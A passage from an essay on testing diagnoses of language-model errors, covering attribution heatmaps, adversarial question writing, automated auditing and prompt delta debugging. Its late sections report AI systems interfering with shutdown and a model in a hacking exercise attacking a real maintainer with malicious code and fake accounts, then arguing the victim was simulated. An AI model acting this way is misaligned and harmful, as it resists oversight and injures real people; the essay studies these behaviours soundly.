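Readers can also explain a cue away. In the both-words bench model, "left" and "how many" have equal scores. A reader would probably pick out "left" and ignore "how many", because we expect the words that ask the question to matter. People are less likely to test highlighted words the more sensible those words look.

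Looking for patterns across a whole dataset depends less on what one reader finds odd. Clustering, for example, revealed the strips of sky that people had missed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) objects that most heatmap studies, including the clustering work, lack statistical tests at the dataset level. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and tests whether the rankings differ between models. A program can do this without knowing the cue in advance, but it needs other models for comparison, and someone still has to work out what a suspicious block contains.

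### Using highlights to beat a model

People do better when they can act on a heatmap immediately. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write quizbowl questions that people could answer but a computer could not. Quizbowl questions are paragraphs of clues that run from hard to easy, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As each writer typed, a program showed a model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that mattered most to its prediction.

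One writer began a question about Johannes Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answered correctly straight away. The writer noticed that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaced it with a description of Pohl's job, and the model then guessed Chopin. Later, the phrase "Variations on a Theme" led the model to Brahms again, until the writer put the phrase in German.

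115 writers produced 1,213 questions, most of them aimed at a search-based system and the rest at a neural network. In a trial, experienced players answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a different neural network, which the writers had never seen, fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on questions aimed at the search system. The best quizbowl program of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

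Several authors said the most useful part was finding out which clues the models had seen many times before. One had used Kraków becoming a free city as a clue to the Congress of Vienna without suspecting that it was a stock clue, and discovered that the model recognised it at once.

It is less clear how much of the success came from the highlights. No comparison group wrote questions with only the model's guesses on screen, and an author could see from those guesses alone whether an edit had worked. In at least one case, an author kept editing the highlighted words, failed to fool the neural network and gave up. The search system also did well on questions written to fool the neural network, so many of the weaknesses they exposed were specific to that network.

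Beating a model on one question also doesn't diagnose a misconception. Wallace and colleagues had to sort a sample of 100 questions by hand to find general patterns. The most common was paraphrasing familiar clues (38% of questions), followed by new clues (26%) and clues that required several steps of reasoning (25%).

### Programs that read attributions

A program can go through far more heatmaps than a person can. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, automated a loop much like the quizbowl one for small models that classify film reviews, news and software reports. An attribution method picks out the most influential word, and a language model removes or weakens it, for instance by changing "superb" to "good". In a second kind of edit, the language model inserts distracting words from examples the classifier got wrong. Other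 programs then check that the new text is fluent and means the same as the original. If it passes these checks but the classifier changes its answer, the result counts as a verified failure.

The approach found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler rules for editing text. The failures showed that some models relied too heavily on names and formatting. But the comparison covers the whole procedure, so the language model's better editing may account for part of the gain.

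The checks on meaning matter here because an edit can change the right answer. One of Chen and Besenk's illustrations changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A classifier that switched from positive to negative might have read the new sentence correctly. However, human annotators judged that the edits accepted by the checks mostly preserved the right answer.

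In this system, attribution chooses the word to edit, and people interpret the failures. A language model may not interpret the scores well. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) gave a language model the attribution scores of another model that made predictions from patients' data. The language model then named mostly the same factors as the other model, and nearly always agreed on whether they raised or lowered the risk. Yet the language model's accuracy improved by only 3 percentage points, a pattern the paper calls "shallow adoption". A language model that reads "left: 4" might repeat that "left" matters without working out what this implies for the next question.

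An earlier automated method compared attributions across datasets, assuming that a word that matters in only one dataset is probably a quirk of that dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) object in *UNMASK* that the method fails when the datasets share the same flaw, as datasets built by similar procedures often do.

### How often do machine-made hypotheses hold up?

The clearest success rate comes from UNMASK, although its language model reads raw text rather than attributions. The model proposes surface patterns in the training data and writes a small program to detect each one. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a particular label and tests them again on held-out data. It then edits each pattern out of a sample of texts while preserving their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's answer changes.

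In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, nine of the ten patterns influenced BERT and six influenced RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. None of the patterns in film reviews passed the test for influence. Even a statistically strong pattern in the data is therefore only a possible influence on a model.

These rates apply only to patterns that had already passed the statistical tests, so the success rate of the raw proposals would be lower. The confirmed patterns included negation words and overlapping vocabulary. Researchers had written about both for years, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Ravuru and Srivastava withheld the labels from the model, but that doesn't rule out this earlier exposure.

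*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of discovery. It describes a system that looks for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning when they judge job, loan and university applications. A language model suggests possible biases, and the system tests each one on pairs of applications that differ in that respect, then corrects for the number of tests. Without using attribution scores, the system found biases across seven models that earlier work had not reported, including one related to fluency in Spanish.

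An agent's instructions can limit what it finds. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language model proposes and tests hypotheses about image classifiers. Its prompt lists kinds of bias to consider, such as setting, demographic group and lighting. Such a list makes the search more systematic but may steer the agent away from anything not on it.

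### Do tools that read a model's internals help?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigator agent on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal state did less well, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

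None of these tools scored the words of a prompt, but heatmaps could fail for the same reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave the agent accurate evidence, but it did not turn that evidence into correct guesses. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to form a hypothesis from what it saw. The unwarned participants had much the same difficulties with heatmaps.

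In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model flags unexpected behaviour, and an agent then tries to find the cause by editing the prompt, usually in 5–15 experiments. An independent judge reviews the results.

Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters called "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number by the first and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. This looks very much like a misconception, in which the model relies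 on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic. The system found it without attribution.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether interpretability tools could help another agent predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. They tried three tools that describe a model's internal activations, and none led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly described them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

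Input attribution might do better, because a leave-one-out score directly measures the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, since those could nearly reveal the answer. CHIVE could help answer the separate question of whether heatmaps speed up discovery. Researchers could give half of the investigating agents a heatmap of each error and the other half the same heatmap with its scores shuffled, then count how many experiments each group needs to find an edit that removes the error.

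## What would make a diagnosis trustworthy?

Suppose attribution has pointed to "left" as the cue in the bench problems. The developer now has a hypothesis, and can test it in seven steps:

1. State the false rule in words.
2. Write down its predictions before running any test.
3. Change the cue in fresh problems.
4. Change low-scoring words as a control.
5. Check which wrong answers appear.
6. Repair the cause and look for side effects.
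7. Repeat the work with another attribution method and another model.

### From a heatmap to a prediction

The diagnosis "the word 'left' causes errors" is too vague to test, because almost any mistake on a problem containing the word would fit it. A better version is "when an addition problem uses 'left' for a side, the model tends to subtract". This specifies the class of problems, the cue and the mistake, so test results can show that it is wrong. "Tends to" also needs a number, such as a predicted error rate at least 10 percentage points higher with "left" than without it.

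Writing the predictions down before testing keeps the developer from changing the rule to fit the results. If the model fails on left benches but not on left shelves, the developer might decide that the rule was about seats all along. That narrower rule may be right, but it needs testing on new problems, because the developer made it to fit the old ones.

Rival explanations should make predictions too, because a result that every explanation predicts can't help to choose between them:

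| Fresh addition problem | "Left" triggers subtraction | Two places cause errors | The model adds carelessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the left bench and on another bench | Often the difference | Often wrong | Sometimes wrong, usually near the sum |
| People on the near bench and on another bench | Usually right | Often wrong | Sometimes wrong, usually near the sum |
| Red cups and blue cups, all on the left shelf | Often the difference | Usually right | Sometimes wrong, usually near the sum |

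### A hundred pairs of problems

The failures that suggested the rule make a poor test, because the developer picked them for being wrong. If the model chooses its words partly at random, it would get some of them right on a second try even if the developer had changed nothing.

So the developer writes 100 new problems without checking whether the model fails them. Each has two versions that differ in one word: "Five people sit on the left bench and three on the other bench. How many people are there in total?" and the same text with "near" for "left". In this invented experiment, the model errs on 30 problems with "left" and on 6 with "near":

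| | Right with "near" | Wrong with "near" |
|---|---|---|
| Right with "left" | 67 | 3 |
| Wrong with "left" | 27 | 3 |

In 70 pairs, both versions had the same outcome, so these pairs can't show which word is worse. Of the 30 pairs that differ, 27 went the predicted way. If the choice of word made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 27 or more in the predicted direction would be

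(4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.000004,

or about 1 in 237,000. The four numbers on top count the ways to get 27, 28, 29 and 30 heads in 30 tosses. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. A developer who had not predicted the direction should double the probability, which would still be tiny.

Replacing "left" lowered the error rate by 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 34, so the result also meets the prediction of a drop of at least 10 points.

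The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the developer wrote only 10 different stories and used each with 10 sets of numbers, the number of independent results may be closer to 10 than to 100. If the model samples its words at random, the developer should either take its most likely answer or run each version several times and compare the averages.

### Changing words that shouldn't matter

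Any edit can change some answers, which is why Mudrakarta and colleagues needed their control phrases. The developer could add "in a quiet park" to every problem, then swap "quiet" for "sunny". Both are ordinary adjectives that have low attribution scores and don't affect the arithmetic. Suppose this swap corrects four errors on the "left" problems and causes three new ones. Seven answers would switch between right and wrong, but the number of errors would fall only from 30 to 29, whereas replacing "left" with "near" reduced it from 30 to 6.

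The control's irrelevant edit corrected four errors, so some of the 27 corrected errors would probably have disappeared after any change. The net fall of 24 is a better estimate of how much "left" contributed.

"Near" could be unusually helpful, so the developer should try other replacements, such as "first" and "right". If "right" produces as many errors as "left", the cue is any word for a side, and it becomes much less plausible that the model confuses two meanings of "left".

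### Which wrong answer appears?

A rule that predicts only that the model will be wrong is easier to satisfy than one that predicts which number it will give. Suppose 26 of the 30 wrong answers to questions containing "left" are exactly the difference between the two numbers. Neither carelessness nor general confusion caused by the word would explain that.

The developer has to choose numbers for which subtracting and copying give different answers. In a problem with 6 and 3, the difference is 3, but a model that copied the second number would also answer 3. With 5 and 3, the difference is 2, which doesn't appear in the problem.

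The other four wrong answers also need checking. If all four differ from the sum by one, they probably have a separate cause, and correcting how the model responds to "left" won't fix them.

### Repairing the cause

If the errors occur because the model misreads "left", clarifying the word should reduce them. The developer adds the sentence "The word 'left' may describe a position", and errors on the 100 problems fall from 30 to 8. As a control, adding "Read the question carefully" instead lowers the errors only to 27, so the content of the first sentence seems to matter.

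The repair also has side effects. On 100 problems in which people really do leave, the model was right 97 times before the repair and 82 times after it. The extra sentence therefore spoils 15 answers per 100 on these problems, while it corrects 22 per 100 on problems about left benches. If users ask about people leaving twice as often as they ask about left benches, the repair does more harm than good, even though it supports the diagnosis.

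### Another method, another model

A second attribution method is mainly useful for finding causes that the first one missed. If the two methods agree, the second adds little once the edits have confirmed the cue, but if they disagree, "left" may depend on another word. When the attribution scores conflict with the result of an edit, the developer should rely on the edit result.

Testing a second model shows how far the diagnosis extends. If the word "left" doesn't lead that model to subtract, the diagnosis of the first model still holds, but the developer can't conclude that language models in general share the misconception.

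### What the experiment leaves unproved

The model got 70 of the 100 "left" problems right, so something besides "left" determines when the error occurs. All 100 also contain "how many", so the experiment can't show whether "left" has its effect alone or only together with that phrase, as in the both-words model. To find out, the developer would need four versions of each problem, with and without each phrase.

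The results also don't show whether the model takes "left" to mean "remaining" or compares the two sides. "Left-hand bench" can only name a side, so the first explanation gains support if this wording removes the errors, and the second looks more likely if they persist.

One developer wrote all the problems and may write more uniformly than real users do. The experiment also did not examine training, so a claim that the model learned the rule from schoolbook problems would need separate evidence.

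### Finding the cause without attribution scores

Most of the evidence above came from edits, so the developer may not have needed a heatmap. Software engineers have long used delta debugging, which shrinks a failing input until every remaining part is necessary for the failure. *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to prompts at Amazon Web Services.

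The program wraps every sentence or paragraph in a unique tag and instructs the model to cite the tags as it reasons. It then searches only the cited parts. It prefills the model's response with a subset of the citations, lets the model finish, and checks whether the error returns. Because the output varies, the program tries each subset several times and counts a subset as failing only if enough runs fail.

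This method works only if the citations are right, so the team tested them on questions about an invented family, using 11 models. When they removed the cited sentences, ten of the models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 23.3%, because it sometimes found a longer route through the family tree. With only the cited sentences, every model scored 100%. When the team removed 95% of the uncited text, the models still scored 85–100%. This last test serves the same purpose as swapping "quiet" for "sunny".

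They also planted false facts in a family description of 42 segments. The model's wrong answer cited 13 of them, and the search narrowed these to seven, which included the planted errors. Removing any one of the seven made the wrong answer disappear. Some of the seven were presumably true, since a chain of inference can need true facts as well as a false one, so a person still has to work out which ones are false.

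The most convincing case comes from a service that checks contracts against a database. It kept reporting that account numbers differed when they were the same. The model cited 21 of the input's 502 tagged paragraphs. After 28 runs, three remained: an instruction, a piece of the contract and the matching database entry. The instruction required 12-digit account numbers to "strictly match" and didn't allow for numbers written with hyphens. The engineers corrected the instruction, and the error disappeared.

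This is close to a complete diagnosis. It has a describable class of inputs (numbers with different formatting), a cue and a successful repair, and it needed no access to the model's weights. Leave-one-out would have taken 503 runs on all 502 paragraphs but only 22 on the 21 cited ones, so most of the reduction in runs came from the citations.

Zhu and colleagues have a second technique for errors that come and go. It runs the same prompt about ten times or more and gives each segment the score

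share of failing runs that cite it − share of passing runs that cite it.

A segment scores 1 if it appears in every failing run and no passing run, and −1 if it appears in every passing run and no failing run. A score of −1 suggests that the model fails when it overlooks that segment. If nobody knows the right answer, the program treats the most common one as correct.

This shortcut is dangerous for misconceptions, because a model that follows a false rule may give the wrong answer most of the time. If the bench model nearly always answered 2, then 2 would count as correct under the vote. The paper's own illustration has the same flaw. It reuses a question about cloud accounts from earlier in the paper, where "yes" is the wrong answer, based on an outdated sentence. In the illustration, seven of ten runs answer "yes", so the three that answer "no" count as failures.

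### Rewording a problem until the model gets it right

Another approach takes even less work because it skips the search for a cue. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) collected wrong answers from five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of school mathematics problems. Each failed problem was paired with one of similar grammar that the model had solved. A language model then rewrote the failed problem in the style of the solved one, and the original model tried again.

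Across all models and datasets, this corrected 1,837 answers. On GSM8K, it corrected between 13% (Gemma) and 32% (Llama) of each model's failures. The models could evidently solve many of the problems they had failed, so a lack of mathematical ability can't fully explain their errors.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar sentence structure caused the failures, but their main experiment doesn't isolate structure. It has no control in which problems are reworded but the grammar stays equally complex, and a rewrite may also remove distracting details or spell out a relationship that the solver had to infer. They also calculate the new accuracy by adding the corrected answers to the old score. This assumes that rewording never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which they could have checked by rewording the solved problems too.

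Their other evidence is a complexity score, which was higher for failed problems than for solved ones in all five models on GSM8K. One of the score's three terms is the total number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so longer problems tend to score higher, although they describe the score as independent of length. Longer problems often need more steps, which could explain the failures even if grammar played no role.

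Rewording is a good first fix if a developer only wants more correct answers. But a developer who doesn't know which change helped can't predict the next failure.

Neither approach has been compared with attribution on the same errors and with the same number of runs, so it is unclear which finds causes faster. For a 20-word prompt, the choice hardly matters, since deleting each word in turn is both a search and an attribution method. Attribution from a backward pass has a clearer advantage when the prompt is long, the weights are available and the cue is a few words inside a sentence. Tagged sentences would help little with the bench problem, where "left" is in the same sentence as both numbers. For a closed model with a long list of instructions, delta debugging looks like the better place to start.

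### A repair that leaves the motive open

Edits can also test explanations of behaviour that worries safety researchers. In one experiment, a model works through easy mathematics problems until a message warns that requesting the next problem will shut it down. Some models have interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, which might point to a drive for self-preservation.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a plainer explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was that the instructions left it unclear whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often the model went along with the shutdown immediately:

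| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

A model that looked around before complying counted as a failure, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The clearer instructions also led OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to comply in all 500 runs each.

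With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that prompt is probably below 0.3%. This result is weak evidence about other prompts, and the researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their final instructions, they also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this second change.

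A successful repair doesn't establish the motive. Gemini may have worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, but still given more weight to an explicit order. Whether the cause was this reasoning or unclear priorities, we would expect Gemini to obey the order, and also to comply with shutdown once the task is finished, when staying on no longer serves any purpose. Compliance after the task is therefore evidence mainly against the explanation that Gemini values its survival for its own sake.

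To separate the two remaining explanations, one could keep the instruction about shutdown and add a different obstacle to the task, such as a limit on which files the model may open. If the model respects shutdown but gets around the new limit, the instruction has suppressed one behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it. The difference matters because nobody can list every unwanted shortcut in a prompt.

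The diagnosis also doesn't extend to every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected how models responded to shutdown, as the DeepMind explanation predicts. But some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions.

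Researchers could have people rate the clarity of each instruction before testing any model on it. Otherwise, every failure in those trials could still be blamed on unclear wording, and no result could contradict the diagnosis.

### When the right information changes nothing

A misunderstanding should disappear when the model gets the missing information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was able to test this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project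 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

During the exercise, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. The obvious diagnosis is that it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by editing the summary of earlier work that the model uses to continue a long task. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet access was real. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and whether the exercise allowed one.

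After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. The information changed what the model said about the situation but not its behaviour, which is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

An edit that has no effect is informative only if the model processed it. Two results suggest that it did. The model's answers changed, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. So the summary could change the model's behaviour, but a prohibition worked far better than facts about the victim. Three attacks in 25 runs is still worrying after an explicit prohibition.

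Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favours whatever conclusion allows it to continue the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so low ability is unlikely to explain the bad arguments.

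The one-sided errors fit motivated reasoning, but they would also fit a model that had learned to expect simulations in hacking exercises, regardless of which conclusion helped it complete the task. Researchers could test this with a harmless task that the model can complete only if a contact is real. A model with motivated reasoning should then make bad arguments that the contact is real, while a model that expects simulations should keep calling it simulated.

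The same investigation shows how hard it can be to confirm a repair. In 100 simulated scenarios like the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. They may behave better or just be better at recognising a test. The equivalent mistake for the bench problem would be to test a repaired model on problems that look like the ones used for the repair.

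### Grading the methods themselves

The steps so far test one diagnosis at a time. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST that grades the methods behind such diagnoses. It has five tiers, and each demands stronger independent evidence than the one before:

1. **Task-aligned foundations.** The model performs well, the explanation reflects how it works, and the information is useful to a particular group of people.
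2. **Rigorous epistemic grounding.** Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which ones are real and which are controls.
3. **Unifying semantic understanding.** The explanations stay stable under small changes to the input, and different readers understand them in the same way.
4. **Scope transferability.** The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where the true cause is known.
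5. **Targeted prospective validation.** The explanations lead to new experiments, and these confirm them.

The framework is applied to four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) look for combinations of factors in biological data. CD-T finds the words and attention heads behind a model's classification of cancer reports. SPEX finds groups of words that act together. Generative causal testing (GCT) turns a model of brain activity into hypotheses that researchers can test with new stories.

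| Tier | SPEX | CD-T | GCT | iRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Partial | Partial | Partial | Robust |
| 2. Expert review | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Stable, shared meaning | Unaddressed | Partial | Partial | Robust |
| 4. Transfer to other tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. New experiments | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust | Robust |

Yu co-authored all four methods, so these grades are not independent. The high marks for iRF are unsurprising because its development inspired the framework. The low marks for SPEX are more credible because Yu had nothing to gain from them.

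Sanchez and Yu credit SPEX with predicting a model's behaviour better than single-word methods, but find its complex groups of words hard to interpret. They examined its use on questions that require several facts, where the only check against human judgement was overlap with a flat list of relevant sentences. Such a list can't confirm that a model combined the sentences in a particular way. SPEX works with any model, but its developers had tried it on only a handful of datasets. The objection on the fifth tier is that SPEX shows which words interact but doesn't propose a way to improve the model's reasoning.

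The third-tier grade fits Qin and colleagues' finding that word groups often change when only the prompt's format changes. The fifth-tier grade seems harsh if we count the altered trolley problem, where SPEX picked out four words and replacing them in a later experiment nearly eliminated the error. That experiment was a new test based on an explanation, and it succeeded, though only on one puzzle.

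Top grades can also rest on small samples. iRF was rated "robust" on the fifth tier partly because laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it suggested for a heart disease. With only five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for that 80% success rate is about 28% to 99%. Testing SPEX on a few dozen altered puzzles, with the suspected words chosen before the test, would be more informative.
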